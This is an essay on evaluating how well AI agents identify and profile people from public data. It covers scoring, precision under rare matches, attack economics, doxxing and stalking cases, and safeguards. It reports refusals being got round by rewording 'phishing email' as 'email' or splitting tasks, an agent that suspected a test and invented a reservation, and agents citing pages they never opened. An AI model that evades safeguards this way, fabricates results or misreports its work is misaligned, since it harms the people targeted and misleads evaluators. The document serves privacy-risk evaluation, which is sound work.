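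To test the product, the tester uses the public service with all its safeguards on and makes the requests that the named actor would make. The same test should include legitimate requests, such as a journalist checking a minister's business interests or a volunteer asking what strangers could learn about them. Without these, a product that refused everything would get a perfect score despite being useless for research.

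A test that counts refusals can give a very different result from one that measures ability. Lin and colleagues report that commercial assistants often declined to profile consenting people, while their own agent, built on freely downloadable models, did so. They give no counts for the refusals, so the size of the gap is unknown. Determined users can often get round refusals, so a high refusal rate is not proof that a model lacks the ability.

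Published studies often combine outcomes that a developer would need to tell apart. Lermen and colleagues put 22 scientists in a single group of "refusals or abstentions", although a refusal comes from the safeguards and an abstention from weak evidence. When Chen and colleagues tested a protective instruction, they counted unreadable answers as successful defences, as well as refusals, even though an attacker who received garbled output could repeat the request.

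The tester should search the logs for the right name as well as scoring the final answer, because an agent may retrieve a name and then withhold it. When Wen and Li told their models to protect privacy, correct identifications fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already retrieved it during the search, and 58% still described what made the person distinctive. Some models named nobody correctly but had retrieved the right person in up to 62% of interviews. If the user can see the search results, withholding the name may give little protection.

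### Scoring the answers

Each attempt should end in exactly one of these outcomes:

- **Correct:** the agent names the right person.
- **Wrong:** it names somebody else.
- **Abstained:** it searches and decides that the evidence is too weak.
- **Refused:** it declines because of what the request is for.
- **Failed:** it runs out of budget, crashes or returns something unreadable.

Precision is the number of correct outcomes divided by the total number of correct and wrong outcomes. Recall is the number of correct outcomes divided by the number of people who could have been identified. A description that fits many people, such as "a travel writer in Canada", counts as an abstention when the task is to name someone.

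The tester should also ask the agent how confident it is, because a careful searcher will act only on the agent's surest answers. Wen and Li let their agents suggest several candidates for each interview. For the six strongest set-ups with search, between 18% and 45% of suggestions were correct. Among the suggestions that the agent had marked "High" or "Very High" confidence, between 89% and 97% were correct. An evaluator who scored every suggestion would have called these agents unreliable and missed how useful they were to an attacker.

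These confidence labels do not mean the same thing for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were right 97% of the time when labelled "Very High" but only 44% of the time when labelled "High". Testers should therefore set a separate threshold for each model on practice cases and keep it fixed during the real test.

Each fact in a profile needs its own score. An agent may cite a page that doesn't support its claim, so Lin and colleagues checked separately whether each claim was true and whether its sources supported it. A true claim with a useless source is still a loss of privacy, but it is harder for a searcher to verify.

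### When most targets cannot be found

Precision in a test depends on how many of the targets have a match to find. Most published tests include only people who can be identified, and a real searcher has no such list. Lermen and colleagues give a formula that corrects for this:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G).

Here π is the share of targets who can be matched, and T and F are the rates of correct and wrong matches among those targets. G is the rate at which the agent names someone when no match exists. The numerator counts correct names, and the denominator counts all the names the agent gives.

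Take an agent with T = 0.5, F = 0.05 and G = 0.02, and let it try 10,000 accounts:

| π | Accounts with a match | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 500 | 230 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 203 | 20% |

The agent is equally good in every row. In the last row, it names someone in only 2% of the 9,900 hopeless cases, but those 198 wrong names are nearly four times the number of correct ones. For even half of its names to be correct, it would have to name someone in fewer than one in 220 hopeless cases.

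In the best-known result, Lermen's web agent named 67% of Hacker News users correctly and 7.4% wrongly, for a precision of 90%. Every one of those users had a match, so the test did not measure G, the rate at which the agent gives a name when there is no match. If G were also 7.4%, the formula would give a precision of 47% when one target in ten had a match. The true G is unknown and could be higher or lower.

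Measuring G takes many cases. When a tester sees no errors in n attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An agent that correctly names nobody in 100 hopeless cases might therefore have a G of 3%. With the same T and F as before, its precision at π = 0.01 would be only 14%.

When Lermen and colleagues matched the two halves of Reddit users' histories, they included about 5,000 hopeless cases, people whose other half was missing. They report that the system could still find at least 9% of matchable users at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match. At that rarity, a single wrong name among the 5,000 would have lowered precision to about 4%, so the finding depends on the system having named none of them at the threshold used. Even then, by the 3/n rule, G could be as high as 0.06%, which would put precision between 1% and 2%. Their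 test supports the claim for moderately rare matches, but the sample is too small to support it for one in 10,000.

A real searcher's π is usually unknown, so the tester should give precision for several values of π. The tester should also publish T, F and G separately so that readers can use their own value of π.

### Sensitive facts and wrong names

To weight facts by sensitivity, Chen and colleagues asked 60 people how invasive it would feel if a stranger learned various things about them. They rated conclusions drawn by combining several sources as the most invasive, but disagreed widely about whether looking into public information violates privacy at all. An evaluator can use such ratings to rank kinds of facts, but not to decide where harm begins.

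If the tester adds the ratings into a single score, thirty publications can outweigh one address. It is clearer to report the share of targets for whom the agent found each serious item, such as a current address, a daily routine, a health condition or a child's school. When the agent names the owner of an account, the tester should rate the information that becomes linked to the name. Marram's name is harmless on a concert programme, but she could lose a job if somebody links it to her posts about gambling.

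The number of people wrongly named matters more than the percentage. At π = 0.1, the agent in the example would wrongly name 23 people for every 1,000 accounts it tried. The tester should report how many of the agent's wrong answers came with high confidence and what each would have accused the person of. The tester can also show the agent's reports to people who don't know the answers and ask whether they would believe them, because a wrong name with three plausible links is more dangerous than one the agent calls a guess.

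An agent may also wrongly name people with full public profiles more often than others, because it can only name people it finds. Comparing the public profiles of the wrongly named people with those of the correct targets would show whether this happens.

### How the test goes wrong

| Problem | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the answer | It names people with search switched off | Report those cases separately |
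| The targets are too easy | Recall drops sharply when the tester removes one or two clues | Report results by number of clues and amount of public coverage |
| The agent finds the answer key | The logs show that it opened the original account | Block the source and repeat the case |
| The automated grader is unreliable | It disagrees with people on a sample | Have a person check every name |
| Pages change | Links die, and repeated cases give new results | Run all models in the same week and repeat some cases at the end |
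| The model notices the test | The logs mention a demo or test, or the agent stops trying | Make the setting more realistic and report the affected cases |
| The agent claims work it did not do | It cites pages that it never opened | Compare its answer with the logs |

How much a model remembers depends on the targets. Models without search knew almost nothing about Chen's academics, but three of the models that Wen and Li tested identified between 15% and 28% of their subjects without search. Those subjects had invited questions from the whole of Reddit, and people who do that tend to be better known. Identifications from memory are real, but they don't show whether the model makes search easier.

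Evaluators can also use the search logs to find where an agent fails. In Wen and Li's tests, agents gave the right name in over 88% of cases once the person had appeared in a search result. An agent that misses most of its targets may therefore need only a better search tool. In that case, a developer who blamed the model's reasoning would underestimate the next version.

Automated graders do well on narrow factual questions. When Baek and colleagues had people review a tenth of the runs, the grader matched their judgments on 99.3% of criteria in the Singapore set and 95.6% in the Korean set. Agreement on whole runs in the Singapore set was lower, at 91.7%, because one disputed criterion is enough to change a verdict. In one case, an agent had read only the titles of some files that contained secrets, and the grader gave it credit for keeping them safe. The human reviewer marked the criterion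 as not applicable because the agent had never faced the risk. A grader could make the same mistake by giving an OSINT agent credit for abstaining when its search tool had crashed.

A grader may also favour a model built by the same company. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* reduced this risk by using a grader from a different model family than the systems it judged. In a naming test, people should check every name, because a grader can easily accept a different person with the same name, and there are usually few enough names to check them all. Two people should mark part of the sample independently. Chen's team did this for about 30% of its facts and reached over 95% agreement.

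In the Singapore and Korean runs, models rarely wrote that they had noticed the test, and all the examples came from the flight-booking task. When a site failed to load, one agent concluded that it must be in a demonstration and made up a reservation. An OSINT agent that suspected the same might invent a plausible name or behave more cautiously than it would for a customer. Testers can see this suspicion in the logs only if the model writes it down, so they can also compare how the agent handles invented targets and volunteers who left similar clues. A large difference in refusals or effort suggests that the agent can tell the two groups apart.

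The result may depend on the test set-up as much as on the model. The two institutes ran the same scenarios with the same models in pipelines they had built separately. On the Singapore tasks, one model completed 58.3% of runs without error in the Singapore pipeline and 35.0% in the Korean one. If a decision depends on a difference of that size, a second team should repeat at least part of the test.

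### A reporting template

The right-hand column describes an invented test, with the same values of T, F and G as before. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Exact version; all runs between 1 and 7 March |
| Version tested | Full ability: rarely refuses. Product: reported on a separate page |
| Actor and harm | Untrained blackmailer with $1,000; exposure of forum users |
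| Task | Name the person behind an account, or name nobody |
| Source of answers | 400 self-linked accounts with links removed; 500 invented accounts with no match |
| What the agent received | Edited posts, 50 to 900 per account; editing rules attached |
| Environment | Live web, read-only; original accounts blocked |
| Budget | 30 searches per attempt; recall still rising slowly at 100 |
| Accounts with a match | 200 correct, 20 wrong, 150 abstained, 12 refused, 18 failed |
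| Accounts without a match | 10 wrongly named, 490 not named |
| Rates | T = 50% (45–55%), F = 5% (3.3–7.6%), G = 2% (1.1–3.6%) |
| Precision | 91% at π = 1; 68% at π = 0.1; 20% at π = 0.01 |
| Search switched off | 12 of the 400 named correctly |
| Baseline | People with web search and no model named 8 of a sample of 40, in two hours each |
| Cost per correct identification | $9 for the agent alone; $19 with ten minutes' checking per name at $50 an hour |
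| Sensitivity | All 200 correct names attached to posts about health or money |
| People wrongly named | 30, of whom 11 with high confidence |
| Grading | Two people checked all 230 names and disagreed on three |
| Signs that the model noticed | Four logs mention a test; results unchanged without them |
| Ethics and data | Board approval; names replaced by codes after scoring; logs deleted on 1 September |
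| Withheld from publication | Prompts, agent code, account names and search trails |

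## From cost per target to expected harm and a release decision

The test measures the cost of finding one person. Before releasing a model, the developer also needs to know how many more people would be harmed once that cost falls, which depends on what else the attacker has to pay for.

### When an attack pays

Someone who attacks for money will go after a person if

p × V > L + A.

V is the gain from a successful attack on that person, and p is the chance of success once the attacker has identified them. L is the cost per correct identification, and A is the cost of acting on it, such as writing to the victim and collecting the money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of online crime, sets a similar condition for attacks on average, which includes the costs of finding suitable victims and turning access into cash.

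If p is one in ten, acting costs the attacker nothing, and the cost of lookup falls from $300 to $3, the attacker needs a victim worth more than $30 instead of more than $3,000. The number of new victims depends on how many people fall between those values. Wealth and fame roughly follow a power law, in which a few people have a great deal and most have little. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* uses this pattern to explain why targeted attackers ignored almost everyone. Effort spent on one victim paid off only if that victim was worth far more than average, and fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

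Under a power law with exponent a, the number of people worth more than V is proportional to 1 ÷ V^a. The number worth targeting therefore grows by a factor of

((old L + A) ÷ (new L + A))^a.

If the exponent is 1 and acting costs nothing, this is 300 ÷ 3, or 100. If acting costs $200 per victim, it is 500 ÷ 203, or about 2.5. The chance of success doesn't affect the result as long as it stays the same.

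| Exponent | Growth if acting is free | Growth if acting costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 3.9 times |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 6.1 times |

A higher exponent means fewer people are extremely valuable and more lie just below the old threshold. The largest figures are impossible in practice because they exceed the number of people available to target. If 1,000 people in a population of a million were worth targeting at the old price, 10,000 times as many would be ten million.

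In every row, cheaper lookup matters most where lookup was the main expense. If exploiting each victim still costs $200, even free lookup would raise the number of victims only 2.5-fold at an exponent of 1. The same limit applies to a gang with a fixed budget, since $10,000 pays for 20 victims at $500 each and 49 at $203.

Wrong names can cancel the saving. If only one name in five is right, as can happen when few targets have a match to find, an attacker who can't tell which one is right must pay the $200 five times. The attacker then spends $1,003 per real victim, about twice as much as with an investigator who is always right.

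The number of victims also grows much faster than the money they lose. Let the exponent be 1, acting free, and the richest possible victim worth $3 million. The combined value of everyone worth targeting then rises by a factor of

ln(3,000,000 ÷ 30) ÷ ln(3,000,000 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 1.7,

while their number rises 100-fold, because the newcomers are worth little to the attacker. An evaluator should report the number of people, because the attacker's gain is a poor guide to the victim's loss. Marram, the invented forum user, might pay a blackmailer $100 and still lose her job.

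### Targeted phishing

A phishing email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the email to one person, which used to take too long for everyone to be targeted this way. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a pet's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account. Finding the names of a million people's pets would have cost far more than the names were worth.

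In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that used language models to search the web for each volunteer, write a profile and compose an email from it. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of targets, thin for 8%, and about the wrong person for 4%. Of the people who received a fully automated email, 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% of those who received an ordinary scam email.

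The researchers also did the job by hand for four targets. It took them about 34 minutes each, of which 23 went on lookup, so lookup was the main expense. At the American wage they assumed, $34.55 an hour, that is about $19 per target, while the tool cost roughly four cents. They estimated that 2.35% of clicks would lead to a payment and that each would bring in $136. The expected income per email is then

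0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.70.

By hand, the attacker loses about $17 on an average target. With the tool, the same target is worth attacking.

The income estimate is the weakest part of this calculation. The 2.35% comes from legitimate marketing, and the researchers left out the time needed to turn a click into money. According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, that step limited the trade in stolen bank passwords because thieves needed "money mules" to pass on the stolen funds, and could use each mule only once or twice before the bank reversed the transfers. A better search tool does not increase the supply of mules, so it would not remove this limit.

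Heiding's experiment also does not show that detailed profiles made people click. The human experts sent one lightly tailored email to everyone in their group, and 54% of those people clicked too. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same 101 participants and click rates, so it is not a second test.

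*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) gives a better answer, based on a much larger field test. The researchers emailed about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. They started with only email addresses, read the first five search results for each one, and used small models on their own hardware.

| Email | Share who clicked | Cost per email |
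|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% | Very low |
| Personalised by models | 10.0% | 3 cents |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | About 7 minutes' work |

At Heiding's wage, a click costs about $17 when a person writes the emails and 30 cents when models write them. An attacker who wants one particular employee would still do better writing by hand, but one who wants any employee would use the models. Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound because larger commercial models wrote better profiles in a small trial. Some of the gap between generic and personalised emails may be due to who received them, since click rates for generic emails varied from 3.3% to 7.6% between subgroups.

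People with the most public information were significantly less likely to click on a personalised email. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and drifted from the facts that would have made the email convincing. An evaluator who scored an agent by the number of facts it found would therefore have misjudged which profiles were useful to an attacker.

Lowering the cost of reading stolen files can also change what criminals do after a break-in. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) argues that attackers have had to choose between tailoring an attack to one rich victim and using the same attack on millions. Ransomware locks every victim's files because everyone wants their files back, even though some victims might pay more to keep a secret. Models could search each compromised computer for such secrets.

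To test this, the researchers ran models over half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The models found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional scanner. They also found evidence that an executive was having an affair with another employee. Reading everything cost $60 to $100 in total, or less than 70 cents per employee, while the scanner cost $1.50 in total. The researchers estimate that the extra expense pays off if a password is worth more than 40 cents and nobody has to check the results.

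The attacker in Carlini and colleagues' scenario has already broken into the computer, so this was not open-source search, but it supports the part of the model about reading costs. They add that errors matter little to a thief, who loses about 10% of the income if 10% of attempts fail. That holds for attackers who can tolerate a failure, but errors do matter to the strangers whom a stalker or blackmailer might pursue by mistake.

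### Stalking and doxxing

Doxxing means publishing or handing out someone's personal details without their consent. In December 2025, the technology news site Futurism asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. According to *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), Grok gave the correct current home address for at least ten of them and the current work address for four others. It attributed some of the addresses to a data broker. Futurism's reporters found it remarkably good at comparing people-search listings with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records.

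Grok has also disclosed details about better-known people. Wilkins reports in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address* that Grok appeared to give the exact home address of Portnoy, the founder of Barstool Sports, after he posted a picture of his vandalised lawn. Stage names protect people much as forum pseudonyms do, and the AI Incident Database lists a case from 2026 in which Grok revealed an adult performer's legal name and date of birth.

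In several stalking cases, the model had a different role. The AI Incident Database describes a Pennsylvania man who pleaded guilty in March 2026 to cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats. He had allegedly tormented 11 women in more than five states, and used ChatGPT as his "therapist". The OECD's *ChatGPT Cited in Stalking and Harassment Case Involving Multiple Women* (2025) classes the chatbot as a contributing factor rather than the direct cause. In Massachusetts, police arrested a man accused of stalking a professor for seven years. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* reports that he allegedly built a chatbot in her likeness that could give strangers her real address and invite them over. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* covers a lawsuit in which a San Francisco woman claims that ChatGPT validated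 her former partner's paranoia and helped him escalate to threats of violence.

There is fairly good evidence that chatbots give out addresses and that some stalkers use chatbots for encouragement. There is little evidence that an AI agent has found a victim whom the offender could not otherwise have found, perhaps partly because investigators do not always learn how an offender got an address. An evaluator should not treat the small number of cases as a measured rate, whether to argue that the risk is high or that it is low.

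The attack-cost model also needs to change for these offenders, because they are not trying to make a profit. The man who killed Amy Boyer gained no money from finding her. For such offenders, V is the strength of a wish, which nobody can observe in dollars, and much of A is the risk of arrest. A stalker usually has one target, so cheaper lookup increases the number of people who try rather than the number of victims each chooses.

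In an invented example, 1,000 people want to find someone who has cut off contact. Twenty of them would persist through five hours of searching, and 300 would spend ten minutes with an agent. If the searchers succeed 80% of the time and the agent 50%, the number of people found rises from 16 to 150. The added users are less determined than the first twenty and probably less dangerous on average, so harm would rise proportionally less than the number of people found. The agent makes little difference for an offender who would have searched for years. Hours of effort and the share of people who give up are better measures here than dollars.

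### Government analysis of purchased data

Governments can already buy records about millions of people. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* cites a 2020 report that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Military branches have also reportedly bought access to an internet traffic database that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

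No staff could read that much, so the bottleneck was reading, not access. Older software could match names or telephone numbers, but a language model can also read reports, transcripts and posts. An analyst can also start with a trait and ask, for example, who in the data is likely to join a protest.

During the Vietnam War, a US Army programme used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, about 67 files per agent. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, 100,000 profiles would cost $100,000 to $400,000. This is only a rough guide to scale, because their AI agents identified account owners rather than compiling political files.

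The cost of acting still matters. A prosecution takes months of work, so cheaper reading will not let an agency bring many more. Adding a name to a watchlist or ordering extra questions at the border takes very little work, so the model predicts that such measures would grow the most. They are also hard to challenge. A thief who acts on a wrong name loses income, but an analyst may act on a doubtful one anyway, fearing more blame for ignoring a warning than for acting on a false one.

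In 2026 these issues led to an open dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic's contract for a pilot programme on classified military systems had barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace these restrictions with permission for "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to exclude it from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

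The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that no further restriction was needed because law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security replies that this depends on what counts as surveillance. Federal agencies hold that they need a warrant to compel a company to hand over phone-location records, but not to buy them. A 2024 policy on purchased data left each agency to decide which datasets were sensitive. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew its predecessor's rules on AI in national security.

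Just Security has the better argument about the definition, since records of a person's movements reveal the same things whether the government demanded or bought them. It documents the purchases and the contracts, but no case of the military using a language model to profile Americans from purchased data. To find out how much the models add, an evaluator could give an agent many invented records and ask it to find everyone with a given trait. The baseline would be trained analysts using their existing software.

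### Adding up small harms

OpenAI's main safety policy sets its severity threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Harms from people-finding are mostly smaller and more numerous. If releasing an agent led to 20,000 more people being exposed in a year, of whom 200 faced stalking or blackmail and two died, a developer could weigh these harms in several ways.

**A single total** converts all harms into one unit. If each exposure counts as $10,000 of harm, 20,000 exposures come to $200 million, a thousandth of the $200 billion bar. Reaching the bar would take 20 million exposures. A total lets the developer compare very different risks and weigh them against benefits. But the result depends almost entirely on the $10,000 figure, and people disagree about how much privacy is worth. A total also treats a small annoyance to many people as interchangeable with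 the death of one.

**A separate privacy threshold** avoids putting a price on harm. Under one possible threshold, the developer must act if an untrained person with $1,000 can correctly name 50 private people behind anonymous accounts, compared with three at the baseline. A test can measure this directly, but someone still has to choose the number 50, and a company could end up with a threshold for every kind of harm. Crossing this one should trigger safeguards and not automatically stop a release, much as Google calls for proportionate measures at its lower capability levels.

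**A limit on volume** caps how many private people one customer can investigate. It reduces the number of victims without anyone having to agree on what an exposure is worth. It does not protect the victim of a stalker who has only one target.

The separate threshold is the best basis for a release decision because it uses what the test measures. A volume limit is one possible response when an agent crosses that threshold through mass use. The single total is still useful for dividing a testing budget, which needs only a rough ranking of risks. It should not be used to clear an agent for release, because almost any number of stalking victims would look negligible beside a catastrophe.

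### Counting the benefits

Cheaper search also makes good uses practical. A reporter at a small newspaper may have only a day to trace the owners of a local company, and a family looking for a missing relative may not be able to pay an investigator. A bank could check whether an applicant's employer exists. In the attack-cost model, these searches, like attacks, are worth doing only when their value exceeds their cost, so they also become more common as search gets cheaper.

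The evaluator should measure benefits against the same baseline as harms. A national newspaper with paid databases gains less from an agent than a local newspaper without them, just as a professional investigator gains less than a novice. It would be unfair to count every story a reporter writes with the agent but only the additional stalking victims.

Some benefits are hard to separate from harms. A man may describe a partner who has fled from him as a missing person, and an agent cannot easily distinguish his request from that of a worried family. In such cases, the agent could send the result to a charity or the police, who would ask the person found whether they want contact. That would preserve most of the benefit to a worried family without giving the searcher the address.

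People who want to check their own exposure need to run the same search as an attacker. Heiding and colleagues suggest sorting what a tool finds by whether it is useful to the person, to an attacker, to both or to neither. A job-seeker may need a public LinkedIn profile but gain nothing from an old page that lists their home address. Items that help only the attacker are the first to remove. A product that refuses all searches for private people would also stop people from checking their own exposure.

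Most of these uses involve a few people at a time, or only the user. Fraud checks are the main exception, since a bank may have thousands of applicants. Limiting how many people a user can search for therefore preserves more of these benefits than refusing all searches for people, as long as banks and similar users can apply for a higher limit.

### Matching safeguards to results

| Test result | Suitable response | Who bears the cost |
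|---|---|---|
| The agent gives out listed addresses of private people | Refusals; removal of listings by data brokers | People with a good reason to ask; brokers |
| It names account owners one at a time | Refusals that work inside agents as well as in chat | Journalists and investigators |
| It names hundreds of people cheaply | Limits on volume; monitoring for bulk profiling | Fraud teams and researchers; customers whose use the company reviews |
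| It often names the wrong person | A stricter threshold for naming anyone | Users who would have accepted an uncertain answer |
| A downloadable model does equally well | Withholding the model; changes at brokers and platforms | Users of open models; site owners and their readers |

**Refusals** require little of the developer and can stop casual requests. Four other chatbots declined when Sherman asked for "someone's home address", but the request didn't include a name, so it was an easier test than the one Grok failed. Google's Gemini named several people-search sites when Sherman then asked where else to look. ChatGPT described such services in general and listed ten by name when asked. Making two more requests and paying a small fee would delay a user by a few minutes.

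Refusals are weaker against agents. The models Heiding tested never refused to research a target. Most refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers asked for an "email". Li got past safeguards on the interview transcripts by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks, and Lermen and colleagues did not need to split it. Strict refusals may most hurt honest users who state their purpose openly and do not try to get around them.

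**Limits on volume** are suited to countering mass misuse, but the available evidence is indirect. Google's search service allowed Czybik's team 100 free queries a day. Looking up 4,010 people would have taken 40 days at that rate, so the team paid $20 to go faster. A limit that anyone can pay to exceed only adds to the price of each attempt. If a $20 account covers ten people, it adds $2 per attempt, far too little to restore a cost of $300. The limit works better if new accounts are hard to get, for instance because the company checks identities. But identity checks burden every customer who wants to search more widely, and some, such as reporters in repressive countries, have good reasons not to identify themselves.

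Monitoring has helped in at least one stalking case, involving a man from Palm Beach County, Florida (Colton, 2026, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*). 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), based on reporting by USA Today, gives the details. In March 2026, the man began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up, and he soon described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents passed two months of his messages to the sheriff's office, and police checked on the woman and arrested him. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation.

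He had spelled out what he meant to do, and he already knew the places she often visited. Someone who asks only for an address gives a monitor far less to notice. Bulk profiling should be easier to spot, because few customers research hundreds of unrelated private people. Even so, rare abuse is difficult to pick out. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* sets out the arithmetic for criminals looking for profitable victims, and it applies equally to a company looking for abusers. If one customer in 10,000 is an abuser and reviewers want one alert in 20 to be right, the warning sign must be about

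(1 ÷ 20) ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000) = 500

times as common among abusers as among everyone else. The other 19 customers have a stranger reading their searches. The company pays for the reviewers, but its customers pay with their own privacy.

**Changes at data brokers and platforms** are the only safeguard here that also works against a model running on an attacker's own computer, as Czybik's did. Brokers could remove private people's addresses by default or check who is buying. They would lose sales, and people with legitimate reasons to search would have to wait or explain themselves. The burden now falls mainly on the people listed, who must ask each site to remove them. Sherman also points out that AI companies have lobbied for the right to collect public records, the same right brokers depend on.

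Removing some public information may not be enough, because people with little of it online still clicked on personalised emails 12.7% of the time in Czybik's test. Universities also need to publish staff names and email addresses. Czybik and colleagues recommend removing unnecessary details and limiting the damage when someone does click, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login. Filtering the emails may be harder. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better in a test by Heiding's team, catching 97% of 363 phishing emails with no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show that the model would rarely flag legitimate mail.

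Before release, the developer should run the product test again with the chosen safeguards on and compare the result with the privacy threshold. If an untrained person with $1,000 can still name more than 50 people, the developer can restrict bulk search to vetted customers, then tighten or relax the limits as it learns how people use the product. Users of a downloadable model can remove its safeguards, so the developer can't rely on tightening them later and should base the release decision on the test of the model's full ability.
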